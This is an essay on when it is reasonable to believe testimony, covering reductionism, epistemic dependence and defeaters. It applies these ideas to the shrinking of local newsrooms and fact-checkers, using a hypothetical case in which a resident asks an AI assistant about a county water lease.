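# Rational Trust in Testimony When the Institutions That Check It Have Weakened

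## What does it mean to trust what we are told, and to do so reasonably?

In philosophy, testimony is any spoken or written statement that someone offers to others as true, which is broader than the word's meaning in court. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts any case of one person telling another something, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018) gives examples such as reading a newspaper, asking a stranger for directions and hearing a doctor's diagnosis. People rely on testimony for nearly everything they believe about history, medicine and what governments do, and even for their own date of birth.

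Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and reasonable belief, asks when a hearer ought to accept testimony. The hearer gets the claim without the observation behind it, and the speaker may be mistaken or lying. Editors, fact-checkers and rival reporters have long helped by testing public claims and discouraging people from spreading false ones. Many newsrooms have since lost much of the staff who did this, while more news reaches people through AI assistants, the chatbots and AI search summaries that answer questions in their own words. Whether it is still reasonable to believe news that arrives this way depends on what reasonable belief requires of the hearer and on how much of the checking other people were doing.

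### Belief, knowledge and defeaters

A justified belief is one that it is reasonable to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares two cases. In the first, a fan hears that her team won last night from a friend who is a highly reliable sports reporter. She has no reason to doubt him, and her belief is clearly justified. In the second, she hears the same thing from a stranger in the street, and it is much less clear that her belief is justified. Reductionists hold that she needs positive reasons, not themselves drawn from testimony, to think a source reliable before she can reasonably believe it. Anti-reductionists hold that she can reasonably believe a source unless she has reason for doubt.

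A justified belief can be false, since even a good sports reporter can misread a score. Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) attributes to Earl Conee and Richard Feldman the view that only the believer's own evidence counts. Process reliabilists hold that it depends on whether the belief came about in a way that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain how. The dispute matters here because, if only the hearer's evidence counts, a newsroom can lose its fact-checkers without changing what its readers may reasonably believe, at least until they hear of it.

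Knowledge requires more than a true belief. A man who flips a coin and feels sure, without any basis, that it will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. A jury that reaches a true verdict because of a lawyer's tricks does not know that the verdict is true either. The traditional analysis therefore defines knowledge as justified true belief, but even that seems insufficient. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, described thirsty travellers who hurry towards a mirage and find real water under a rock at the very spot. Their belief that there was water there was justified and true, but they were merely lucky. The same can happen to someone who reads an invented news story about an event that, by coincidence, really took place.

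A source is reliable on a subject if most of its statements on that subject are true. The subject matters because the same friends who are nearly infallible about which music they like may be poor guides to politics. A source can also be reliable without the hearer having any idea that it is, as the stranger with the football score may be.

A defeater is information that removes the justification for a belief, by showing either that the belief is probably false or that its source is unreliable. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of someone who spoons what he takes for sugar into his coffee from a bowl labelled "sugar", then tastes salt. His belief that the bowl held sugar was reasonable until he tasted the salt, but not afterwards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes two kinds of defeater.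 If Mary sees a sheep in a field and the owner then tells her that there are no sheep there, she has a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think her belief false. If a visitor to a factory sees red widgets on the assembly line and the superintendent then explains that red lamps are shining on them, the visitor has an undercutting defeater, because the widgets may still be red but their looking red no longer supports the belief that they are.

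Another case from the same entry is closer to how news travels. Mark believes that his computer has a hardware fault because his wife told him that Peter, an expert, thinks so. Later he finds out that the opinion came from John, who knows little about computers. Mark has learned nothing new about the machine, but he has lost his reason for the belief. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. A witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book, and Tom's mother then claims that Tom was abroad and that his twin brother was in the library. If the mother turns out to be a compulsive liar and the twin never existed, the witness may again believe that Tom stole the book.

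### Believing on other people's evidence

Mark could not have diagnosed the fault himself. People are in his position about most things. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on other people's knowledge or checking for beliefs one cannot verify oneself. The phrase comes from John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which opens with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburetor.

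His argument starts with two people, A and B. A has evidence for some claim, while B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig holds that B's belief is then rational, even if B has never made the inquiry, lacks the talent ever to make it, and can neither judge A's evidence nor understand it. Hardwig puts himself in that position with respect to relativity, citing his losing struggle with freshman calculus. He argues that if such beliefs were irrational, so would be a very large share of what people in any complex culture believe, with the absurd result that the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be.

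Hardwig thinks B's reasons for believing A are odd because they concern A and not the claim itself. He points out that the case for the claim gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence for it, and that a chain of people deferring to one another must end with someone who has examined the evidence. An opponent can reply that a competent person's belief is also evidence, since it makes the claim more likely. The reply seems right on the ordinary understanding of evidence, but it does little harm to Hardwig's position, because he says most of his conclusions need only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's.

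Hardwig argues that someone who followed Kant's maxim to think for oneself on every subject, instead of trusting experts, would end up with crude and untested beliefs, though a talented person might avoid depending on any particular expert. Asking around does not restore independence either, because a patient who consults several physicians about the local cardiologists now depends on the physicians as well.

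Experts are no better off. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors, which reported an experiment on charmed particles, short-lived particles that contain a charm quark. William Bugg, one of the physicists, told Hardwig how the team did it. After the team had spent some 50 person-years on the equipment, about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 more collecting data. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. They were all experimentalists, so none could make the theoretical revisions that the result might call for. Most theoreticians could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the apparatus. Hardwig concludes that if anyone knows the result, either a person can know something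 "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the community as a whole knows it.

So B needs good reasons to think that A did the work and reported it honestly. Hardwig allows that a layman may refuse to defer on the ground that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He adds in passing that such failings matter less among experts, because biased or dishonest peers "will be found out". The layman therefore depends both on the expert and on the peers who would catch the expert. On Hardwig's account, he can seldom catch the expert himself, because by asking questions he might spot the more obvious quacks but no others.

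### Relying on a source and trusting it

People often depend on things they would not say they trust. The philosopher Richard Holton describes relying on something as planning on its happening, which a person can do while having doubts. Trust, by contrast, opens a person to betrayal. Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* recalls the neighbours who set their day by Kant's regular habits. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had made no commitment to them. Baier also writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust", and gives the example of a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, counting on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

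For Baier, trusting people differs from relying on them because it means depending on their good will towards oneself. Critics object that people trust strangers without presuming good will. This objection is strong for news, since few readers suppose that a court reporter wishes them well personally. Two alternatives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* fit news better. For Margaret Urban Walker, someone who trusts others expects them to act as they should, as well as predicting that they will. For Katherine Hawley, trust includes the belief that others have a commitment to do what they are trusted to do. Either account lets us distinguish relying on a source, which means acting as if it will be right, from trusting it, which also means expecting it to answer for errors by correcting them, explaining how they happened and accepting some penalty.

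Accounts of trust differ on whether we can trust someone who is motivated by fear. In Baier's shop example, counting on other people's fear of the guards is only reliance. Walker, however, includes "fear of penalties for poor performance" among the motives that a trustworthy person may have. If she is right, readers can trust a reporter who checks her facts partly because a rival would enjoy exposing her mistakes. If readers had to watch the reporter themselves, past some point they would be monitoring her instead of trusting her. Having other people do the checking is useful partly because it spares the hearer from having to monitor the speaker.

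Trust can be reasonable and still turn out badly. The encyclopedia entry on trust calls trust justified when it rests on something like good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. A patient who chooses a surgeon with excellent references has justified trust even if the references are forgeries. A reader who believes an anonymous blogger for no reason has unjustified trust, but it is well-grounded if the blogger happens to be scrupulous. Hardwig accepts that, on his own view, one person can have good reasons to believe something false, and even to defer to another who has no good reasons at all. So whether a single answer turns out true or false does not show whether it was sensible to believe the source.

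Some philosophers accept that trust can also be rational because it benefits the person who trusts. A patient in an emergency room may do better to trust the physicians simply because it keeps her calm. Such benefits are irrelevant to whether a news report is true, and "reasonable" here concerns only truth.

Whether it is reasonable to trust a speaker also depends on the surroundings. Nobody can assess every speaker, so people need a default attitude, and philosophers dispute whether one default suits all conditions. Tony Coady defends trust as the general default for testimony. Karen Jones argues that the right default varies with the social climate and the subject. On her view, the same claim from an equally honest-looking speaker can deserve belief in one town and suspicion in another.

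### What checking institutions do

A checking institution is an organisation that tests other people's claims and imposes consequences on those who spread false ones. Newsrooms, fact-checking groups and scientific journals are examples.

The institutions that check testimony find errors before publication, so readers never see the errors they remove. The charm experiment shows this within a single team. A few people drafted the article for the other authors to correct, and the team then met to argue over its methods of analysis. An editor does the same job by sending a reporter back to call an official a second time.

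Sound and video recordings help keep speakers honest by exposing errors afterwards, which Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, calls "acute correction". She argues that deepfakes, which are recordings fabricated with machine learning, threaten this role. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denial. In 1974 he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter during an interview. She had recorded it on her phone, and he was out of office soon after she released the recording.

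Recordings also deter false testimony. Rini calls this effect "passive regulation" and considers it the more important one. People who know that a recording may surface have a reason to be careful and sincere, even if they are neither by nature. After Donald Trump dismissed James Comey as director of the FBI in 2017, he hinted that he had tapes of their conversations, then admitted a month later that he had none. Rini thinks the mere possibility of tapes had already given Comey a strong reason to tell the truth. She suspects that false testimony has become much rarer since recording devices spread, though she offers cases and no measurements. The mechanism is plausible, since it requires only that speakers think exposure is possible.

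A recording can be used to correct what people say only if someone demands, examines and publishes it, so correction requires organisations as well as devices. Gavin Wilde (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about deepfakes in *Pyrite or Panic?*, where he looks to institutions rather than digital tools for better safeguards.

An institution is hollowed out when it keeps its name and outward form after losing much of its ability to check claims. If a newspaper keeps its title, website and daily headlines but its reporters no longer call officials back to check what they said, readers get no notice of the change, whereas they would if the paper closed. They may go on believing it for reasons that were good ten years earlier. Officials are likely to notice sooner, because they can see that reporters have stopped coming to their meetings.

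### The water lease

We can test these ideas on an invented case. A county resident hears people say that the county board has leased its water system to a private company. She did not go to the board's meeting and knows nobody who did, so she asks an AI assistant whether it is true. The assistant says yes and links to a web page as its source. The local paper still publishes as it always has, but it now has only one reporter, who did not attend the meeting.

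The resident is in B's position, but with more links between her and the evidence than Hardwig's formula requires. For her belief to have any basis, someone must have watched the vote or read the lease, and someone must have reported it accurately to whoever wrote the page. She cannot tell from the answer whether that happened. She has no defeater at the moment. She would have a rebutting one if the county clerk told her that the board had put off the vote. She would have an undercutting one if she found that the page concerned another county with a similar name, though the lease might still be real.

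She may well be right about the lease, in which case her trust will have turned out well. Whether it was reasonable is harder to settle, partly because of the newspaper. She has read it for years and assumes, without much thought, that it would correct a false story about the water system. She doesn't know that its one reporter was elsewhere, that nobody there could therefore catch a mistake about the meeting before it spread, or that whoever wrote the page had less to fear from getting it wrong.

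## What did journalism check, and how much of that checking is left?

A newspaper's checking began with sending reporters to events. A reporter who sat through a county board meeting could compare the chairman's later account with what she had heard, and a colleague at the courthouse could do the same with a lawyer's account of a trial. *Political Consequences of the Endangered Local Watchdog* (Urban Affairs Review, 2020), a summary of research on mayoral elections, adds that such reporters got to know city officials, civil servants and other people with a stake in local decisions. Reporters could call these contacts when they doubted a statement.

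Back in the newsroom, she had to tell an editor where each claim came from, and the editor could ask for another source or hold the story. But Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, point out that American news organisations have long taken care to quote public figures correctly, but have often declined to question whether a contested claim was true, even when they could have verified it. Their explanations include a norm of objectivity, fear of accusations of bias and staff cuts. If the paper in the water-lease county reported that the chairman expected lower bills, readers could be fairly sure that he had said so, but they had much less reason to think that anyone had checked the figures.

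Other newspapers could expose what the local one got wrong or left out. *Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) describes the case of Bell, a city of about 37,000 people near Los Angeles whose local paper closed in the late 1990s. The town manager, Robert Rizzo, had started on $72,000 a year in 1993. In July 2010 the *Los Angeles Times* found that he was earning $787,637, and that the police chief earned 50% more than his counterpart in Los Angeles. Two months later the district attorney charged eight officials, alleging that they had stolen $5.5 million. Residents had long wondered how their officials could live so well, and one activist said that many had tried in vain to interest the media. The big papers nearby had too few staff to watch a place like Bell, so the exposure came more than a decade after the local paper closed.

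Reporters in court may also have affected what became public. Researchers writing in the Columbia Journalism Review found that after a newspaper closed, prosecutors were more likely to offer plea deals in corruption cases than to take them to trial. They suggest that newspapers may have pressured prosecutors to see cases through. With a plea deal, no witness has to testify in open court, so the public has less evidence to judge by, even if the defendant is guilty.

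When an error got past all this, a paper could print a correction to tell readers what was wrong, which also embarrassed whoever had made the mistake. The International Fact-Checking Network requires its member organisations to have a corrections policy and to document their sources well enough for others to repeat the check.

Fact-checking organisations rule on whether public claims are true, which ordinary reporting often did not do. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes how two of them reach a verdict. At PolitiFact, which concentrates on American politicians, editors and reporters agree on one of six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire". At RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia, three people check each claim with help from specialists, and then the whole team decides. The work is slow and needs experts, so no fact-checking organisation can keep up with what people post in a day. It also depends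 on the earlier checks, because a fact-checker needs a record of a meeting to test a chairman's account of it.

### What happens when a newspaper closes

The best evidence on what this checking achieved comes from places that lost it. Gao and his co-authors studied the interest that local governments pay on their bonds. Lenders charge more when a government seems wasteful or when they cannot easily find out what it is doing, so if newspapers helped with either problem, borrowing should cost more after a newspaper closes. The study covers 204 closures between 1996 and 2015, in counties that had no more than three daily papers. From three years after a closure, the interest rate on new bonds was 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) higher. For bonds repaid from a particular project's income, the rise was 10.6 basis points. The study's best-known figure, an extra $650,000 for each bond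 issue, assumes a rise of ten basis points on an average issue of $65 million lasting ten years. At 5.5 basis points, the extra cost would be about $360,000.

A failing local economy could both close a newspaper and make lenders wary, so the study tries in several ways to separate the effect of a closure from that of economic decline. Counties that lost a paper paid 7.3 basis points more than neighbouring counties of similar population that kept theirs. A closure raised rates by 10.3 basis points where there had been few papers, but had no significant effect where there were many. The study also uses the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took revenue from newspapers and reached different areas at different times. Its arrival made a closure about ten percentage points more likely, and the closures it caused raised rates by four to six basis points. This last test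 assumes that Craigslist did not affect bond rates in some other way, which seems reasonable. Since the estimates are all in the same direction and of similar size, economic decline is unlikely to explain them.

Borrowing costs seem to have changed because governments behaved differently. After a newspaper closed, government pay rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of all wages in the county, or $1.4 million for the median county, and the deficit grew by about $53 per resident. The effect on interest rates was about as large in states with high internet use as in states with low use, so websites had not taken over the newspapers' role, at least by 2015.

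Companies also broke more rules after local newspapers closed. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) combined newspaper closures between 2003 and 2015 with records of 26,450 violations of federal rules, on matters such as workplace safety, pollution and fraud, at 10,647 sites belonging to listed companies. It used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change at sites that had lost a newspaper and subtracts the change over the same period at sites that had not, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, with the increase concentrated in counties that had had only one paper. The true increase is probably larger, because the data include only violations that an agency detected, and local papers sometimes help to uncover wrongdoing.

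Local newspapers seem, on average, to have restrained the companies around them, even though they get part of their income from local employers' advertising and earlier research had found that they slant their stories in those companies' favour. Gao and his co-authors mention that local media played down an environmental disaster caused by a toxic chemical from DuPont, the largest employer in the area.

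The evidence on corruption is less consistent. Brad Greenwood and Ted Matherly found that political corruption increases after local papers close (summarised in George Mason University, 2024). But Nikki Usher and Sanghoon Kim-Leffingwell compared the 94 federal court districts from 2003 to 2019 and found no significant link between the number of newspaper jobs and the number of corruption prosecutions (described in The Journalist's Resource, *Public corruption prosecutions rise where nonprofit news outlets flourish, research finds*). Prosecutions rise both when officials steal more and when more of them are caught, so losing reporters could raise the number through more corruption and lower it through less detection. The same study found that prosecutions rose after a nonprofit news outlet opened in a district, and were more likely where such outlets had more money from donors. This suggests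 that reporting helps to expose corruption and that the reporters need not work for a newspaper.

### Papers that stay open with fewer reporters

Most places that have lost reporters still have a newspaper. Gao and his co-authors give some idea of how coverage shrinks at a failing one. They counted articles about mayors, councils and budgets in papers that later closed. These papers published about 150 such articles a year until two years before the end, then 130 in the year before closing and 80 in the year they closed. Articles about football fell in about the same proportion, so editors were not singling out local government for cuts. Of the 296 papers that dropped out of the study's data, 152 were still publishing, but on fewer than four days a week. The study counts these as closures because such papers usually cut their reporting too, and it finds much the same effect when they are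 excluded.

According to The Journalist's Resource, Erik Peterson followed 70 American newspapers from 1994 to 2014 and found that a paper published 500 fewer political stories a year for every 12 reporters it lost. Meghan Rubado and Jay Jennings studied 246 mayoral elections in 46 Californian cities served by 11 newspapers, and found that fewer candidates ran where the papers had cut their staff severely. In interviews, reporters and editors at those papers described a shift from setting the local agenda to reacting to events (University of Texas at Austin, 2019). Such a paper can still print the board's announcement of a water lease, but its reporters are less likely to have asked about the lease before the vote.

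These studies all measure either how people in power behave or how much newspapers publish, not whether what the public hears has become less accurate. It is plausible that officials who spend more freely when nobody is watching are also less careful about the truth, but showing that would take separate evidence.

### Does the threat of a fact-check make politicians more accurate?

Nyhan and Reifler's experiment comes closest to supplying it. In the months before the November 2012 election, they randomly divided 1,169 state legislators, from nine American states where PolitiFact had a local affiliate, into three groups. One group received three letters reminding them that PolitiFact was operating in their state and that a bad rating could damage their reputation and their chances of re-election. Each letter came with two examples of "pants on fire" ratings. Another group received letters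 saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, in case knowing they were being studied was enough to make legislators careful. The third group received no letters.

Before election day, 22 legislators (2.8%) in the two groups that received no warning had their accuracy questioned by PolitiFact or in a news article, compared with 5 (1.3%) in the group that was warned. The letters do not seem to have silenced the warned legislators, who did not appear in the news less often or put less on their websites. Those legislators may, however, have made fewer specific, checkable claims.

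The result rests on 27 people. The test looked only for a reduction, and the main result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance in a test for a difference in either direction. The letters reminded politicians of a fact-checker that already existed, so the experiment does not measure what happens when one opens or closes. It does support the idea that some politicians take more care when they are thinking about the risk of exposure, as Rini suspected of people who know that a recording may surface.

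### How much is left in 2026

Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Medill School of Journalism at Northwestern University, which found 238 U.S. counties with no local news source. That was 26 more than a year before, the largest one-year increase in at least five years. Medill also counted 170 newspaper closures from July 2025 to August 2026. Its previous count, over a period of the same length, was 136, and half of those papers had small independent owners, according to Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025). About 5,400 newspapers remain, 40% fewer than in 2004. The Blade, in Toledo, Ohio, plans to stop publishing on December 31 and lay off 116 people, according to Editor and Publisher's *Toledo Blade files notice of Dec. 31 closure* (2026).

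Newspaper employment has fallen faster than the number of newspapers. The Gazette, citing Medill's 2025 report, puts it at 365,460 in 2005 and 91,550 twenty years later. The *Local Journalist Index* (2026), published by Rebuild Local News, a group that campaigns for local journalism, puts the number of local journalists at 7.8 per 100,000 residents, down from about 40 in 2002.

Counting counties therefore understates the loss. The Southern Illinoisan, a regional paper in Marion, Illinois, still publishes online every day and prints three editions a week, but it has only three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, an investigative reporter who used to work there, told the Local News Initiative that no one routinely gets to the outlying counties, though she described the remaining staff as "doing great work". A county can also have an outlet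 in its largest town and none elsewhere. For this reason, What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025) argues that Medill's method does not suit every part of the country.

According to the journalism institute Poynter, a Medill survey published in February 2026 found that people without local news take in about as much information as others do, from social media feeds, influencers and gossip, and do not believe they are missing anything. If so, most of them have no defeater for what they hear, meaning no reason to doubt it.

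Fact-checking organisations have declined much less. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), compiled for the Duke Reporters' Lab, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. The lab is a research centre that has tracked these projects since 2014. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost twenty years, when its writer took a buyout.

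Money is the main problem for fact-checkers. Early in 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, ended its programme of paying fact-checkers in the United States, though it still pays them in other countries. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries. Of those that described their finances, 67.2% called themselves vulnerable and 8.8% said they were in crisis. About 38% had cut staff during the year. Meta's programme supplied an average of 34.3% of their revenue, down from 45.5% the year before. More than a third of the organisations still in the programme got over half of their income from it, so a decision by one company could close many fact-checkers at once. The organisations were also checking fewer subjects. The share that covered climate science, for example, fell from 75.2% to 55.5%. These losses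 don't show up in a count of fact-checking projects, just as the loss of reporters doesn't show up in a count of newspapers.

Journalism is under pressure outside the United States too. Ryan found that Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas each lost a handful of projects in 2025. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok. The end of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, reduced spending on media in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. In some countries journalists face physical danger. Rosie Pioth, the founder of Fact-Check Congo, fled the Republic of the Congo after receiving threats over her reporting on a 1982 airport bombing. The studies of newspaper closures all concern the United States, and their figures may not apply to countries where governments rather than advertisers are the main threat to a newspaper. Foreign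 reporting can sometimes help in those countries. Heese and his co-authors cite research showing that Russian companies improved their governance after critical stories in the British and American press.

Trust in news has also fallen. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 countries and territories for its 2026 *Digital News Report*. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that 37% trust the news, the lowest share since the institute began measuring it in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48. These figures don't directly measure whether the news has become less reliable, since people may lose trust in a careful newspaper for bad reasons and keep trusting one that has cut back on checking. Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% over the same year.

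### What has grown

Over a longer period, the number of fact-checking projects has grown, from about 180 at the end of 2016 to 437 today. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, notes that today's number is also higher than the 419 recorded in 2020. In the fact-checkers' own survey, 62% said their audience grew in 2025. New projects have opened in South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and some American newsrooms have begun publishing short yes-or-no checks of factual claims.

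Local news has gained new outlets too. Medill identified 287 start-ups between 2022 and 2026, according to Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). About 75 of them opened in the past year. The number of nonprofit news organisations in the United States grew from fewer than 25 in 2009 to nearly 400 by May 2023, and Usher and Kim-Leffingwell's results suggest that these organisations help hold officials to account.

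It is doubtful that the new outlets make up for much of what has been lost. They have been slow to appear in rural areas, where many of the closures are, and nonprofit outlets had an average of five staff in 2023, including those who do no reporting. Urban Affairs Review's summary found no evidence that online outlets had replaced reporters who go to council meetings. That finding and the one on internet use and bond rates both come from data that end by 2016, before most of today's start-ups existed, so neither can show what those start-ups are doing now. A new outlet can replace an old one in a particular town, but across the country far more outlets have closed than opened.

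### Did the checkers deserve to be trusted?

Many people would say that little of value has gone, because fact-checkers were always partisan, and there is evidence for part of this charge. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) analysed the output of six fact-checking organisations, three in the United States and three in India, from 2018 to 2023, and scored how each portrayed leading politicians on a scale from −1 to 1. Donald Trump scored −0.48 at both PolitiFact and Check Your Fact and −0.61 at Snopes. Overall, the American organisations were between four and seven times as negative about Republicans as about Democrats. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) examined 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked over 15 years and found that the two organisations were uneven in picking up false statements that mentioned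 politicians.

Fact-checkers reject the charge of bias. Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told its 2026 conference that they had been accused of bias "even when we made every effort to be fair". But people who try to be fair can still be biased, and fact-checking leaves room for error. Nyhan and Reifler, who broadly favour fact-checking, accept that some checks drift into punditry or quarrels over the meaning of words.

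Unequal treatment does not prove bias either, because a fair checker would be harder on a party whose politicians made more false statements. The scores cannot show whether this happened or the checkers went looking for falsehoods on one side. To find out, someone would have to draw statements from both parties at random and have people rate them without knowing who made them. Even collecting the statements is hard. Nyhan and Reifler found it infeasible to assess everything the legislators in their study said in a single campaign.

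One study of selection gives the charge little support. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) examined which political narratives fact-checkers took up around an election. Right-leaning narratives were slightly more likely to be checked than left-leaning ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real difference.

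Comparing organisations is a better test of their verdicts. Organisations with different staff and owners seldom disagree, though they should do so often if verdicts depended mainly on their writers' politics. Nyhan and Reifler cite an analysis by Michelle Amazeen that found very high agreement among the leading American fact-checkers when they rated the same or similar claims. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at Twitter posts to which users had replied with links to professional fact-checks. When a post had several such replies, the linked verdicts agreed 97.9% of the time on average. Some replies may have linked to the same fact-check, so the figure probably overstates agreement between organisations.

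The organisations agree much less about what to check. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) reports an analysis that compared nine fact-checking sources' choices among 880 sentences from the 2016 American presidential debates. All nine agreed on only one sentence, seven agreed on 12, and four agreed on 97. An organisation could therefore rate every claim it checks fairly and still give a misleading impression of a politician through its choice of claims.

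High agreement on verdicts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because organisations can be compared only on claims that more than one of them chose. The study of election narratives found that just 22% had been checked by a single organisation, and that those checked by several were the most prominent and the easiest to debunk. Nearly any competent checker would get those right. Agreement also counts for more when sources are independent, so that one's error doesn't make another more likely to make the same error. Fact-checkers often consult the same experts and official statistics, and 81% of those in the network's survey said they worked with other fact-checkers. If they share a mistaken assumption, it can lead them all to the same wrong verdict.

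So the charge of partisanship weakens some uses of fact-checking more than others. When several organisations have checked a plain factual claim and called it false, a reader has good reason to disbelieve it. If more of one party's statements appear on a list of falsehoods, she has much weaker reason to conclude that the party lies more. She can infer very little from the fact that nobody has checked a claim, because most claims are never checked. PolitiFact would probably never look at the county's water lease, for example.

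## Do we need reasons before we believe what we are told?

Reductionists think we need reasons before we believe what we are told. Their view goes back to David Hume's *Of Miracles*, a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume saw no necessary connection between a person's saying something and its being true. He argued that we believe witnesses only because experience has shown that the facts usually match their reports. He therefore treated testimony as ordinary evidence, which a wise person believes more or less firmly depending on how reliable similar reports have been. Hume thought we should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they say, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently.

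Hume also explains why reports usually match the facts. People remember things fairly well, they are inclined to tell the truth, and they feel shame "when detected in a falsehood". They can feel that shame only if someone finds them out. For us to be fully confident in witnesses to a miracle, Hume requires, among other things, that they have a great deal to lose if caught lying, and that the event be so public that a lie would certainly come out.

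Hume's example of a place without such checks is Paphlagonia, in what is now northern Turkey, where a false prophet called Alexander began his career. Hume says the people there were ignorant, and nobody had enough standing to contradict the stories that travellers carried abroad. Alexander went on to win followers of high rank in Rome, and the emperor Marcus Aurelius staked a military expedition on his prophecies. Hume thinks the philosophers of Athens would have exposed him at once if he had started there. The writer Lucian exposed him only because Lucian happened to pass through Paphlagonia.

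Scholars disagree about what kind of experience Hume had in mind. On the usual reading, each hearer relies on her own record of reports that proved true. Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, argues instead that experience teaches us about human nature, and that this knowledge justifies believing testimony. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, takes Hume to mean that experience shows which features of testimony tend to go with truth and which with falsehood. *Experience and Testimony in Hume's Philosophy* (2012) goes further, arguing that Hume appeals to experience that people share and so was not a reductionist.

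The choice of reading matters when conditions change. A source's past record doesn't show that the source is about to become less reliable. But someone who knows that people tell the truth partly because they fear being caught lying can expect more falsehoods once liars are rarely caught.

### Testimony in general, or this speaker now

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if she has no undefeated defeater and has positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think the report reliable. A friend's recommendation of a newspaper therefore counts as a reason to trust it only if the hearer's own perception, memory and reasoning give her grounds for trusting the friend.

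Global reductionists look for reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. If a friend says that he has a new puppy, the hearer can reason that what people tell her has usually been true, so he probably does have one. Local reductionists look for reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. The hearer may have known the friend for years and seen for herself that he told the truth about his earlier pets.

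Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends local reductionism and calls global reductionism hopeless. Children take their language and basic picture of the world on trust, so no adult can set aside everything she learned from others and begin again. She also thinks we would learn little from a general figure for the reliability of testimony, because people are nearly always right about some subjects and often wrong about others.

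Her own condition is weaker than the encyclopedia's. She requires only that a hearer's reasons not depend on the word of the speaker the hearer is assessing. The hearer may therefore use what other people have told her to decide whether to believe that speaker.

### The argument from gullibility

Fricker argues against the anti-reductionist claim that hearers have a right to assume, without evidence, that a speaker is trustworthy. One argument for such a right is that people do gain knowledge from testimony but generally cannot confirm for themselves that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must be entitled to assume it. Fricker agrees that people gain knowledge from testimony, but holds that hearers can confirm a speaker's trustworthiness.

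Fricker argues against the right itself, which she calls "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". For a statement to be true, the speaker must normally be sincere and her belief correct. Nothing guarantees either, and on some subjects lies and honest mistakes are common. Fricker adds a general rule: if a significant share of things of some kind lack a feature, it is irrational to conclude that one of them has it merely because it is of that kind. So it is irrational to believe a statement merely because someone has made it.

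The case of an anonymous blogger supports the view that hearers need positive reasons to believe what they are told. Without that requirement, a reader who knew nothing against the blogger could reasonably believe whatever he posted. Opponents can reply that it is also a fault to be too suspicious of people who have done nothing to deserve it, but this reply is more persuasive for a neighbour than for an unknown website.

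The argument's strength depends on how common false statements are. Jonathan Adler, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony, suggests that we overestimate how common they are because we remember them and hardly notice the huge number of true statements about the time, the weather or where a friend is. He seems right about such everyday statements, and Fricker treats them differently from other testimony. But if weaker checking lets through more false statements about public affairs, her argument gets stronger there.

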